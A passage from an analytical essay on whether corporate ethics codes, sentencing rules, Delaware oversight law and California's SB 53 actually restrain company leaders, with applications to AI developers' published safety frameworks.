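The phrase "watered down" suggests that the codes used to be stronger. The Truth on the Market commentator had predicted that companies would weaken their codes to need fewer waivers, because announcing a waiver is unpleasant, and that investors would end up with less information. But the commentator admits that Rodrigues and Stegemoller's findings don't confirm the prediction, since the codes may have been just as weak before 2002. The commentary also rejects their suggestion that a code violates Section 406 if it doesn't forbid related-party transactions,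 calling that reading a stretch.

Companies amend their codes much more often than they announce waivers. Four companies reported new or revised codes on a single day in January 2011, according to CCH. *A thematic analysis of code of ethics disclosures*, by Cullinan, Holowczak and colleagues, covers all 2,121 Form 8-K filings about amendments and waivers from 2004 to 2020, about 125 a year, but does not give a separate total for waivers. If companies continued to file about six waivers a year, waivers would make up about one filing in twenty.

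Most amendments may be harmless. Cullinan and colleagues used software that groups documents by shared words and found four main topics: waivers, updates and clarifications, the merging or splitting of codes, and substantive changes. Updates and clarifications became the largest group over time, while the total number of filings fell. These categories don't show whether a substantive change made a code stricter or looser, so the question that Truth on the Market raised remains open.

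Cullinan and colleagues also found that share prices did not change significantly after the filings, but trading volume and price volatility did. They suggest investors disagreed about what the news meant. If some investors buy because they think a new code is an improvement and others sell because they think it hides a problem, trading can rise while the price stays about the same. The lack of a price reaction therefore doesn't prove investors ignored the news. This point applies less directly to Rodrigues and Stegemoller's 36 waivers, because most of the later filings concerned amendments.

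### Langevoort's defense of weaker codes

Langevoort agrees that Section 406 achieved little but thinks Congress never gave it much chance of success. In the same act, Congress banned company loans to senior executives, so it could forbid a conflict when it wanted to. For other conflicts, it only required companies to report changes and exceptions to their codes. Langevoort considers the provision mainly rhetorical and is reluctant to blame the SEC, which had to write many more important rules at the same time, or lawyers, who don't usually feel obliged to close a gap that Congress left.

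Langevoort also disputes Rodrigues and Stegemoller's idea of a sound code, arguing that a code needs to prohibit only conflicts that an officer hides or that are unfair to the company. A typical code has officers report a conflict and lets directors with no stake in it judge whether the deal is fair, much as state corporate law does. This is often sensible, because a complete ban would hurt shareholders if, for example, the chief executive's family offered the company a warehouse at half the market rent.

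This argument makes the 70 cases less significant, since many of those codes may have been ordinary ones that let the board decide on conflicts. It applies less to the 33 cases where the company's code seemed to forbid the deal.

It also implies that such a code restrains leaders only if the directors who judge their deals are independent and careful. Enron's code gave its board the power to judge such deals, and the board approved the finance chief's conflict of interest. Still, an officer who has to explain a deal to the directors is under more pressure than one who can proceed alone, and lying to them would be a clear breach of the code.

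Langevoort doubts that broader disclosure rules would catch the worst deals, because officers who are cheating the company will hide the important facts anyway. In Langevoort's view, the main benefit of such rules is that investors can sue under federal law when the concealment comes to light. The threat of a lawsuit, rather than the code itself, could still deter some officers.

### Finance codes and corrected accounts

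Ahluwalia, Ferrell and colleagues (2018), in *Sarbanes–Oxley Section 406 Code of Ethics for Senior Financial Officers*, reached a much more favorable conclusion by studying companies' accounts instead of their waivers. They measured restatements, which are corrections to financial results a company has already published. They recorded which companies had a special code for senior financial officers in 2005 and checked again in 2011.

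In a sample of 176 Fortune 500 companies, only 67 had a special finance code in 2005, and the number later rose to 77, according to Belmont University's *Belmont Business Ethics Professors Validate Effectiveness of Sarbanes-Oxley 406*. Venzuela (2016) reports in *Study validates effectiveness of Sarbanes Oxley 406 Financial Code of Ethics* that companies with these codes caught misreporting earlier and had significantly fewer restatements over time. Ahluwalia and colleagues concluded that adopting such a code improves the integrity of financial reporting.

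The other companies included some that relied on an existing general code, which the SEC's rules allow. Ahluwalia and three co-authors explain in a later summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Does Being Ethical Pay for Firms?*, that they counted a company as having a finance code only if it had written a customized one after the act passed. The study therefore compares customized codes with a mixture of general codes and no code.

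Other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act encouraged accurate accounts. Section 404 required reports on companies' internal controls, the checks meant to catch errors and fraud. The American Accounting Association (2017) describes research suggesting that audits of these controls can give early warning of fraud. *Shine a light* (2019) found that after the act, companies became more likely to replace their chief executives following a restatement, partly because media coverage of misconduct had a stronger effect. A chief executive who might lose the job over false accounts has a good reason to prevent them, whatever is in the company's code.

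These reforms affected companies with and without customized codes, so they can't explain a difference between the groups unless the groups responded differently. In a hypothetical example, restatements fall from 10 to 4 at companies with customized codes and from 10 to 7 at the others. If both groups responded alike, the reforms could explain a fall of three in each group, but not the additional fall of three at companies with customized codes.

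The better accounts could result from the code or from the kind of company that writes one. A company with a diligent audit committee is more likely both to draft a special finance code and to spend heavily on internal controls. In that case, the code would be a sign of careful management rather than the cause of the better accounts. In *Characteristics and financial performance of no-ethics-code firms*, Persons compared 94 companies that had no code for their principal officers with 94 that did, matched by country and industry. The companies without codes had poorer financial performance, which suggests that the two groups differed in more than their codes.

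The later study by Ahluwalia and co-authors makes this problem look more serious. It used the same sample of 176 companies and took account of size and industry. In the three years after 2005, companies with customized codes were 25 percent more profitable than those without, and their market value was nearly 10 percent higher relative to their assets. A short document for a few finance officers is unlikely to have raised profits that much. More likely, better-run companies were more inclined to write one, which could explain the restatements too.

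Some of the other results also warrant caution. According to the summary, companies with customized codes paid up to 16.3 cents less in audit fees per dollar of assets, but an audit of a large company normally costs far less than one cent per dollar of assets, so the units must be wrong. Companies with customized codes had more shareholder disputes in the early years and 57 percent fewer in the five years after 2011. Ahluwalia and co-authors suggest that data limitations may explain the early result, but the same limitations could affect the later one.

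Restatements are also an imperfect measure. As with recorded offenses, a high count may mean only that a company is looking harder for errors, and a company that hides its errors issues no restatements.

### Reporting rules and conflict rules

Rodrigues and Stegemoller's results are compatible with those of Ahluwalia and colleagues even if finance codes do improve reporting, because the two studies concern different parts of the same kind of code. When a code requires accurate accounts, detailed accounting standards help define what is accurate, and an outside auditor checks the company's figures every year. A finance chief would gain very little by weakening the code, because the law would still require accurate accounts.

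Rules on conflicts of interest are much easier to adjust because the company decides which conflicts its code covers and who may approve them. An auditor can check whether the company has disclosed a deal with an officer, but the directors usually decide whether the deal is fair.

*Strategic Compliance* (Min 2023) provides broader evidence for this explanation. Min collected the internal policies of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Most of their policies on insider trading (trading shares on confidential information) were stricter than the law, but their policies on related-party transactions often excluded whole categories of deals. Min argues that companies write strict rules where outside enforcement is strong and lenient ones where it is weak. If so, company policies would do little to make up for weak outside enforcement.

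These findings complicate the earlier argument that a company has more reason to police conduct that costs it money. That argument implies stricter rules on unfair deals with officers than on inflated accounts. The studies suggest that outside checks can matter more than who gains from the misconduct. The evidence isn't conclusive, because many of the deals that Rodrigues and Stegemoller found may have been fair, and public filings don't show how often boards rejected such deals.

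## Records of who is punished

If written rules restrain leaders, companies should at least sometimes punish the leaders who break them. Court statistics, a survey of fraud investigators and counts of dismissed chief executives give some idea of how often that happens. Each covers different kinds of misconduct, and all omit misconduct that nobody discovered.

### Senior people in corporate sentencing

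As Arlen's calculation showed, a company's culpability score rises when its leaders are involved in a crime, by an amount that depends on the company's size and the rank of the people involved. The U.S. Sentencing Commission uses the term "high-level personnel" for directors, executive officers, heads of major units and large owners. "Substantial authority personnel" also includes plant managers, sales managers and others with considerable discretion, such as someone who can set prices. Involvement includes willful ignorance, which means knowing enough to be suspicious and not investigating, so the rules can apply to executives who, in Laufer's account of blame-shifting, "wink" at wrongdoing.

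| Employees | Who was involved | Points added to the culpability score | Organizations, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 or more | High-level personnel | 5 | 3 |
| 1,000 or more | High-level personnel | 4 | 0 |
| 200 or more | High-level personnel | 3 | 3 |
| 50 or more | Anyone with substantial authority | 2 | 9 |
| 10 or more | Anyone with substantial authority | 1 | 9 |
| Any number | Nobody with authority, or the organization had fewer than 10 employees | 0 | 12 |

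The counts come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* and cover the 36 organizations that judges scored under these rules that year. In the first three rows, widespread tolerance of the crime by people with substantial authority has the same effect as one senior leader's involvement.

The score sets the range of multipliers for a base fine, which usually reflects the gain or loss from the crime. If the base fine is $10 million, a company at the starting score of five faces a fine of $10 million to $20 million. If the company has 5,000 employees and its finance chief took part, the score rises to ten and the range doubles to $20 million to $40 million. With an effective compliance program and nobody senior involved, the score would be two and the range $4 million to $8 million.

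Grilli and colleagues found that, over thirty years, 58.3 percent of the organizations that judges scored received points for involvement or tolerance. In fiscal 2025, the share was 67 percent.

These percentages mostly describe small businesses, although they make corporate crime look like a problem of leadership. About 70 percent of the organizations sentenced over the thirty years had fewer than 50 employees, and fewer than 5 percent were publicly held. At a roofing company with 20 employees, the person who sets the prices may also own the business, and a code of conduct would hardly restrain someone who could discard it. The most common increase was a single point. In fiscal 2025, only six of the 36 organizations received the larger increases that depend on high-level personnel or widespread tolerance.

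The scoring rules also exclude environmental crimes and most food and drug crimes, for which judges set fines in other ways. Companies can commit these crimes to save money while outsiders bear the harm. The figures on leaders' involvement therefore omit many of the cases most like a risky product release.

### Credit for compliance programs

Almost 90 percent of the organizations sentenced over the thirty years had no compliance program. Of the 11 that earned credit for an effective one, six had fewer than 50 employees. Seven of the 11 also received points because people with authority were involved in the offense. The rules allow both if the person involved was below the top rank or the organization was small, provided it can show that its program was effective anyway.

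Since 2010, a larger company has also been able to keep the credit when a senior leader took part in the crime. Its compliance staff must report directly to the board and not have been involved, the program must have found the crime before outsiders did or were likely to, and the company must have reported it promptly. A case that met these conditions would be strong evidence that a compliance program had caught a leader. None of the 11 organizations reported its own crime, so none could have qualified this way.

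Sentencing data are not enough to conclude that programs fail to catch leaders. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*, a summary of fiscal 2025, explains that the data include only convictions and leave out agreements in which prosecutors defer or drop a case. Prosecutors consider a company's compliance program when they decide whether to offer such an agreement, so the companies with the best programs may never be sentenced.

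In 62 percent of the 2025 cases, prosecutors also indicted at least one individual. Owners made up 23 percent of these individuals, board members 13 percent, and managers and supervisors 10 percent. The remaining 54 percent were not high-level officials, and some may not have worked for the organization.

Grilli and colleagues found that the share of individual co-defendants with high-level authority fell from 73 percent in fiscal 2000 to 26 percent in fiscal 2021, though it was still 57 percent in 2018. Prosecutors may have charged more junior people, or leaders may have kept a greater distance from the crimes. The mix of companies also changes each year, and with only about a hundred cases annually, a few large ones can change the figure substantially.

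### Fraud against the employer

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, regularly asks its members about frauds they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from around the world. It defines occupational fraud as using one's job for personal enrichment by deliberately misusing the employer's resources or assets.

The ACFE survey almost entirely covers conduct against the firm, so it would not normally include price-fixing or the release of an unsafe product. Theft or misuse of assets appeared in 90 percent of cases, and corruption, which includes kickbacks and conflicts of interest, appeared in 45 percent. False financial statements appeared in only 6 percent but had the highest median loss, $1 million. This category is the most likely to benefit the company for a time, although ACFE still treats the company as the victim.

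| Rank of the main perpetrator | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Dismissed | No punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | 75% | 2% |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | 68% | 2% |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | 52% | 12% |

Owners and executives caused median losses more than nine times as large as those caused by employees, yet they were six times as likely to escape punishment by the organization. Earlier theory suggested that a code should work well against a chief executive who steals from the company, because the company loses the money. Based on these figures, rank appears to give some protection even when the company is the victim.

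But ACFE does not separate owners from hired executives, and an owner who takes money from the business has nobody above them to impose a punishment. The gap in dismissals is also easier to explain than the gap in punishment. In 8 percent of all cases the organization allowed or required the perpetrator to resign, and in another 8 percent it reached a settlement. If executives resign or settle more often than other perpetrators, a smaller share of them will be counted as dismissed.

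Investigators named an override of controls as the main weakness in about a fifth of fraud cases at every rank, despite executives' greater power to override them. Unlike in cases at lower ranks, investigators blamed a poor "tone at the top" in another fifth of cases involving owners and executives.

The survey can't show how likely an executive is to commit fraud, because ACFE asked each investigator to describe only the largest case since January 2024. This favors the costly frauds that executives tend to commit. Executives make up much less than 16 percent of most workforces, but that doesn't establish that they offend more often.

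### Chief executives who lose their jobs

Boards do dismiss chief executives for breaking codes. Nestlé dismissed Laurent Freixe in September 2025 over an undisclosed romantic relationship with a subordinate, which the company said had breached its code of conduct. Earlier that year, the retailer Kohl's dismissed Ashley Buchanan, who had directed it into a multimillion-dollar consulting deal with a woman he was in a relationship with, Fortune (2025) reports. The company's ethics code required him to disclose the relationship, and he had not. Rodney McMullen, who had led the grocery chain Kroger for 11 years, resigned after an investigation found that his personal conduct had violated its business ethics policy, according to Fortune.

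The Kohl's case involved the kind of conflict of interest that Section 406 was supposed to bring into the open. Under the typical code that Langevoort described, the directors could have approved the deal if Buchanan had disclosed the relationship.

Chief executives are rarely dismissed for ethical lapses. Strategy&, PwC's consulting arm, tracks changes of chief executive at the world's 2,500 largest public companies. Karlsson, Aguirre and Rivera (2017), in *Are CEOs Less Ethical Than in the Past?*, counted 18 such dismissals in 2016, fewer than one for every hundred companies. These dismissals rose from 3.9 percent of all changes of chief executive in 2007–11 to 5.3 percent in 2012–16. Karlsson and colleagues doubt that chief executives had become less honest, and attribute the rise to closer scrutiny by the public, regulators and the media.

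The number jumped in 2018, when accusations of sexual misconduct forced out several well-known executives. The Daily Herald's *More CEOs were forced out for ethical lapses in 2018* reports that ethical misconduct accounted for 39 percent of the 89 forced departures that year. Berman Tabacco's *Time's Up for Bad Behavior in the Corner Office* attributes 35 percent to poor financial performance and 13 percent to conflict with the board or investors. Ethical misconduct had never before ranked first in the study's 19 years.

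A newer tracker gives a much lower figure. *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (exechange, 2025) reports that about 33 percent of the chief executives who left companies in the Russell 3000, a broad US index, from 2017 to 2025 were forced out, but only about 1.6 percent of all departures were removals amid allegations of misconduct. Part of the gap probably comes from company size. Karlsson and colleagues found that in North America and Western Europe, even among the 2,500 very large companies they studied, the largest quarter dismissed chief executives for ethical lapses at more than twice the rate of the others. The two counts also define misconduct differently.

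Karlsson and colleagues also found that 24 percent of dismissed chief executives who chaired the board had lost their jobs over ethical lapses, compared with 17 percent of other dismissed chief executives. They conclude that combining the two jobs raises the risk of misconduct. But a chief executive who chairs the board may also be harder to remove for poor results, in which case ethical lapses would account for a larger share of dismissals.

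### Private behavior and profitable decisions

The recent cases suggest that boards enforce codes against chief executives mainly over relationships, conflicts of interest and expenses, and seldom over decisions that made the company money. The large counts are a poor test of this because they combine personal and corporate misconduct. Strategy& defines an ethical lapse as a scandal or improper conduct by the chief executive "or other employees", and its examples range from sexual indiscretions and inflated résumés to bribery and environmental disasters. A chief executive's hidden affair and a company's pollution of a river would therefore fall into the same category.

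Consulting.us' *More CEOs ousted for ethical lapses, finds PwC's Strategy& study* illustrates the mixture. Its examples from 2018 include Les Moonves of the broadcaster CBS, who left after allegations of sexual assault that he denied, and Matthias Müller of Volkswagen, who left after the emissions scandal. Volkswagen's cheating was done on the firm's behalf, but Müller became chief executive only in September 2015, after the scandal broke. His removal is therefore weak evidence that boards punish the leader who was in charge during such a scheme.

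Even enforcement against leaders for personal conduct may be recent. Fortune (2019) reports that the Conference Board attributed five of 18 forced departures in 2018 to personal conduct, but only one from 2013 to 2017. According to Allwork.Space (2025), personal conduct led to at least two of 40 chief executive departures at large US companies in 2025, those at Kroger and Kohl's.

Larcker and Tayan's *Scoundrels in the C-Suite* has the most detailed evidence on what boards punish. They searched news coverage from 2000 to 2015 and found 38 chief executives whose questionable but not clearly illegal behavior had attracted significant attention.

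| Behavior | Share of the 38 cases |
|---|---|
| Lying to the board or shareholders about personal matters, such as a criminal record or a false degree | 34% |
| An affair with a subordinate, contractor or consultant | 21% |
| Questionable use of company funds | 16% |
| Objectionable personal behavior or abusive language | 16% |
| Offensive public statements | 13% |

The chief executive lost the job in 58 percent of the 38 cases. Questionable use of company funds almost always led to dismissal, while boards differed in how they handled all other misconduct, including false credentials. This fits the theory that boards act most reliably when the company is the victim, although the finding about company funds rests on only six cases. In about a third of all cases, boards took other steps, such as cutting a bonus, removing the title of chairman or amending the code of conduct.

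Larcker and Tayan's list contains no product decisions, and their method was unlikely to find any. They searched for words such as "lewd", "lying", "romantic" and "rude", so they would probably have missed a chief executive who lost the job for rushing out an unsafe drug. They also set out to exclude plainly illegal acts, which removes most bribery and price-fixing.

One of their cases does involve conduct that may have helped the company. The chief executive of First Marblehead, a student-loan company, used personal money to buy expensive gifts for employees of a major client. The gifts could have made the client more loyal, but the board considered them unethical and ended the appointment. Three years later, the company rehired the executive to improve its performance.

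There is good evidence that boards will use a code against a chief executive's private behavior and private dealings. It is plausible but unproven that they seldom use it against profitable decisions, because nobody seems to have counted such cases separately. Boards may also have an innocent reason for the difference. A hidden relationship or a false expense claim is fairly easy to prove. But directors who think a product launch was reckless may have approved it themselves, and the code may have no rule about launches.

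Publicity gives boards another reason to act on personal scandals. Larcker and Tayan found that share prices fell by an average of 3.1 percent relative to the market in the three days around the first news story. But the median fall was only 1.1 percent, and shares rose at 11 of the 38 companies.

### Hidden causes and missing cases

Companies don't always give the real reason for a departure. When the chief executive of the medical-device maker Stryker left, the company cited "family reasons". News of an affair with a former employee came out 20 days later, and Larcker and Tayan classed the departure as a dismissal. If the story had stayed private, any count based on announcements would have listed the departure as an ordinary resignation.

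Errors can also run in the other direction. A board unhappy with poor results may use an old breach of the code to make a dismissal quicker to justify and cheaper. Many exits are negotiated, and both sides may prefer a vague announcement. Larcker and Tayan had to judge which resignations were really dismissals, and counted those that coincided with the first reports or followed public pressure on the board.

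Companies also handle many cases at lower ranks privately. In the ACFE survey, 46 percent of organizations did not refer the fraud to the police or prosecutors. About half of those organizations thought internal discipline was enough, and 35 percent feared bad publicity.

Boards can also seem more tolerant of one kind of breach because it is detected less often. Suppose 100 chief executives hide a relationship in breach of their companies' codes, and another 100 approve a dangerous product in breach of their companies' safety rules. Boards learn of 30 of the relationships but only four of the product decisions. If they dismiss the chief executive in half of the cases they learn of, the record will contain 15 dismissals over relationships and two over products. Boards would seem far more lenient about products even though they had treated both breaches alike.

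Records of punishments do not include chief executives who considered a forbidden act but decided against it because of the code. A low count of punished chief executives could mean either that codes prevent breaches or that boards ignore them.

### Wells Fargo

At Wells Fargo, branch staff under heavy pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for. These staff kept their jobs or earned bonuses, and the bank could show investors impressive sales figures. The false accounts themselves brought in little money, so the scheme falls somewhere between conduct against the firm and conduct on its behalf.

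The order in which people paid for it is clear from the public record.

| When | Who paid | Penalty | Who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2016 | About 5,300 employees | Dismissal | The bank's management |
| September 2016 | John Stumpf, chief executive, and Carrie Tolstedt, head of the retail bank | Loss of about $41 million and $19 million in stock awards | Independent directors |
| April 2017 | Stumpf and Tolstedt | Loss of about another $28 million and $47 million | The board |
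| January 2020 | Stumpf | $17.5 million and a lifetime ban from banking | The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator |
| 2023 | Tolstedt | $17 million and a ban from banking, then three years' probation for obstructing a bank examination | The same regulator, then a federal court |

Management had been enforcing the rules against junior staff for about five years before the directors took anything from the two leaders. They acted only after regulators and the Los Angeles city attorney announced $185 million in penalties on September 8, 2016, and senators questioned Stumpf in public. Stumpf retired that October.

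Many of the dismissed employees had broken clear rules, and the bank would have deserved criticism for keeping them, so this sequence does not prove that the leaders used their staff as scapegoats. But thousands of similar breaches were also evidence of a problem with the sales targets, which only senior managers could change. Dismissing employees one at a time allowed the bank to enforce its code without reconsidering the strategy that kept producing breaches.

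The board's lack of information made this easier. According to the independent directors' report of April 2017, management told a board committee in 2015 that the bank had dismissed about 230 employees, and directors learned the true figure only from the settlements in September 2016. The directors had an interest in showing that managers had misled them, and they could have asked harder questions after Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015. Even so, the board could discipline the chief executive at any time, but the people who knew how many employees the bank had dismissed worked for him.

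## Court rulings and statutes on leaders' duty to follow company rules

The Wells Fargo directors could say that managers had kept the scale of the problem from them. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, that defense works only if directors honestly tried to find out. Directors and officers owe the company a duty of loyalty. If they breach it, stockholders can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Courts have held that the duty of loyalty includes a duty to oversee the company, but they have seldom used it to make leaders follow the company's own rules.

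### Caremark, Stone and the duty to look

Directors' duty of oversight comes from *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, pleaded guilty to mail fraud over payments to doctors who referred patients, and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. It had given employees a written guide that prohibited paying for referrals. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting legal violations to them. He also wrote that a claim that directors failed in this duty is possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

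The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and made it part of the duty of loyalty. This matters because a Delaware company may excuse its directors in advance from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. Directors breach the duty if they set up no reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. In *Stone*, a bank had paid $50 million because employees had not complied with a law against money laundering. The stockholders lost their case against the directors because the board had put considerable resources into a compliance program and received regular reports.

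Most later suits also failed because nearly every large company has some kind of reporting system. A suit involving an ice cream company was an exception.

### Blue Bell and Boeing

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) is a Delaware Supreme Court opinion about Blue Bell, whose ice cream caused a listeria outbreak in 2015. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its staff. According to the stockholder's complaint, inspectors had been finding problems at the plants since 2009, including condensation that dripped into the food. The company had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew of these results, but the board's minutes from 2014 do not mention them. The only time the directors discussed sanitation that year, an executive told them an outside audit had gone well.

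The directors pointed out that Blue Bell had safety manuals for employees, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections. Strine replied that this showed only that managers were nominally following standard requirements. Food safety was "essential and mission critical" to a company that sold little except ice cream, yet the board had no committee on it, no regular schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The company's written rules for employees therefore did not satisfy the leaders' own duty.

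The court was deciding only whether the suit could go ahead, so it assumed the allegations were true. The standard is also low, since judges ask whether the board tried to set up a system and generally don't ask how well it worked.

In 2021, the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had no regular process for discussing it. The court let the suit proceed, and the parties settled for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid, so even a very large settlement may not cost directors any of their own money.

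Severe risks are arguably as central to an AI developer as listeria is to an ice cream maker, so a board with no system for hearing about them would be vulnerable to a lawsuit. Anthropic's board receives every risk report, so it would be very hard to claim that it had no such system. But the reports would also be evidence of what the directors knew. If the board ignored an alarming finding in one, stockholders could argue that the directors had consciously disregarded a red flag.

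### An exception to zero tolerance at McDonald's

Laster (2023), in *In re McDonald’s Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, held that officers owe the oversight duty too. The case concerned David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources. At a staff party in November 2018, more than 30 employees saw him pull a female employee onto his lap. The compliance department concluded that he had acted inconsistently with the company's Standards of Business Conduct.

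McDonald's had a zero-tolerance policy on sexual harassment, but its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, recommended making an exception for Fairhurst, a close friend. The board's audit committee agreed, in effect waiving the policy. Fairhurst kept his job after giving up half of his target bonus and signing a "Last Chance" letter. A year later, the board dismissed Fairhurst after another incident and dismissed Easterbrook over a prohibited relationship with an employee.

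Under the ruling, an officer must make a good-faith effort to gather the information needed to do the job, and deal with red flags or report them upward. The chief executive's duty covers the whole company, while other officers' duties mostly cover their own areas. A stockholder must still show bad faith. Laster found it reasonable to infer bad faith from allegations that Fairhurst had ignored employees' complaints and repeatedly harassed people himself.

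The ruling also treated Fairhurst's own harassment as disloyal. Laster gave several reasons for doubting that Fairhurst had acted in good faith, including that he had violated company policy. A company's rules can therefore help stockholders prove their case. But Fairhurst had also broken the law and acted for selfish reasons, and an officer who breaks a policy to increase the company's profits has a better defense.

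The directors, however, were not held liable for approving one lenient exception to a strict rule. In March 2023 the same judge dismissed the claims against them, according to Goodwin (2023), a law firm. The stockholders had not alleged enough to suggest bad faith, according to JD Supra. The company had by then reviewed its harassment policy, improved training and hired outside advisers.

An AI company's head of safety may owe a similar duty to pass on warnings, such as test results suggesting that a model is dangerous. But the duty applies to officers, and whether it would cover someone like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is unclear, because the company's policy describes that person only as a designated member of staff.

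### Breaking the law and breaking a company policy

Delaware has a stricter rule for leaders who deliberately break the law. A leader who knowingly makes the company break the law is disloyal, even if the crime is profitable. In 2011, after an explosion had killed 29 miners, stockholders of the coal company Massey Energy accused its leaders of flouting mine-safety rules to increase production. Strine, then a judge on the Court of Chancery, wrote that Delaware "does not charter law breakers", and lawyers now call this kind of accusation a Massey claim.

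No equivalent rule covers a company's voluntary policies. For example, if the law requires a toymaker to test each product for 500 hours and the company's own policy requires 1,000, the extra 500 hours are voluntary. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors made a decision in good faith, on an informed basis and in the company's interest, and normally refuse to second-guess it.

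| Hours of testing before the launch | Rule broken | Likely result for directors who chose this knowingly |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | The law and the policy | Disloyal, even if the launch makes money |
| 600 | The policy only | Usually protected, if they were informed and had no personal stake |
| 1,000 | Neither | Protected |

The protection extends to disastrous decisions. Strine notes that the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight suit against Citigroup's directors even though the bank had lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. Courts would probably treat a lawful but reckless product launch similarly, at least if the directors had discussed the risks.

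This gap is defensible because if every departure from a policy could lead to a lawsuit, companies would write fewer policies and directors would hesitate to abandon bad ones. But it also means that the law restrains leaders least when they make strategic decisions, which is also when employees are least able to stop them.

Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations, the form that Anthropic uses, let only stockholders sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public's interests. At a listed company, the stockholders suing must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A hospital harmed by a company's reckless product release could not bring such a suit unless it owned enough stock.

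### Codes as aspirations

Investors have also tried to enforce codes through securities law, which prohibits companies from misleading them about important facts. Courts have mostly rejected their argument that a company misleads investors by publishing a code that its leaders are breaking.

Hewlett-Packard strengthened its code after a spying scandal in 2006, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, publicly endorsed it. Hurd resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had violated the code, partly by submitting inaccurate expense reports that concealed his relationship with a contractor. The share price fell and a pension fund sued. In 2017, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit. It reasoned that a code is "inherently aspirational" and describes how people at the company should behave, without guaranteeing that they do. Otherwise, almost any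 misconduct at a company with a code could become securities fraud. The court also noted that regulators, through the rules that implement Section 406, expect companies to publish codes.

The Second Circuit reached a similar result in 2019 in a case against the health insurer Cigna. Cigna had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with Medicare's rules, and its code stressed integrity. In January 2016, regulators barred the company from enrolling new members in some Medicare plans because of serious violations. The court considered Cigna's statements too general for a reasonable investor to take as an assurance that the company was complying.

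More specific statements can lead to a different result. In 2014, the Second Circuit allowed investors to sue JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels. Its prospectus had described pollution-control equipment and teams that monitored the environment 24 hours a day, and these details could have led investors to believe that the system was working. The investors alleged that the company knew at the time that the equipment was failing to prevent pollution.

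AI safety frameworks contain both general assurances and specific statements that can be checked. Anthropic's statement that it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal resembles Cigna's general assurances. Its promise that at least 200 employees will see the full risk report is closer to JinkoSolar's statements about its monitoring teams, because anyone with access to the company's records could check it. The case would be even clearer if a company falsely claimed to have already completed a required test. Courts would therefore probably not treat an entire framework as aspirational, but they might well treat its most important and least precise promises that way.

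Investors would face other obstacles. A promise isn't false merely because the company later breaks it, so they might have to show that its leaders never intended to keep it. They would also have to show that they lost money when the truth came out, which would be hard if the breach had raised the share price. Still, securities suits can name executives personally, and Anthropic's sale of shares to the public has greatly increased the number of people who could bring one.

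### California makes the framework binding

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) makes one kind of company policy legally binding. It applies in full to developers that have trained a very large AI model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must write and publish a safety framework, then "implement" and "comply with" it, so a company that breaks its own framework now also breaks state law.

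This could also change the position of leaders in Delaware. A chief executive who knowingly releases a model in breach of the framework is now making the company break the law as well as its own policy. Stockholders could then bring a Massey claim, and the business judgment rule would not be a defense. No court appears to have decided such a case, but the argument follows quite directly from existing rulings.

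The strictness of the duty depends on the framework, because SB 53 requires companies to describe their approach to ten subjects, such as risk thresholds, outside testing and the security of model weights, but sets no minimum level of safety. If a framework lets an officer decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company may comply by having the officer decide. The law may even encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since precise promises are easier to break. The disclosure rules for ethics codes carried a similar risk.

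Companies can also choose which document to put their promises in. OpenAI (2026) says it keeps practices that go beyond the law in its *Preparedness Framework*, so it could argue that SB 53 requires it to follow only its *Frontier Governance Framework*. But the two documents overlap, so a court might decide that SB 53 requires it to follow both.

### Amendments, false statements and complaints

SB 53 gives a company 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification. OpenAI allows itself the full 30 days, while Anthropic promises to publish by the day a change takes effect. The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve the change, so it allows a company to release a model under a loosened rule before publishing the new wording.

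By the time it releases a new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took to fulfill the framework, so an attentive reader might notice if a step from the old version was missing. In the earlier model of a leader's choices, these rules make amending the framework slightly less attractive, while the duty to comply makes an open breach considerably riskier.

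SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the prohibition extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Unlike a securities suit, a case under this rule does not require an investor who lost money. The rule applies wherever the statement appears, so OpenAI could not avoid it by moving a claim to the *Preparedness Framework*. But it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a chief executive who sincerely but unreasonably insisted that a model was safe could not rely on the exemption.

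Large developers must also give employees who work on severe risks an anonymous way to report dangers or violations. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, but it may withhold a report from any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. These rules help address the lack of a specific procedure in Anthropic's policy for complaints about the chief executive. They also strengthen the oversight duty, because directors who have received a complaint can't easily claim later that they didn't know.

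### New York, Illinois and the European Union

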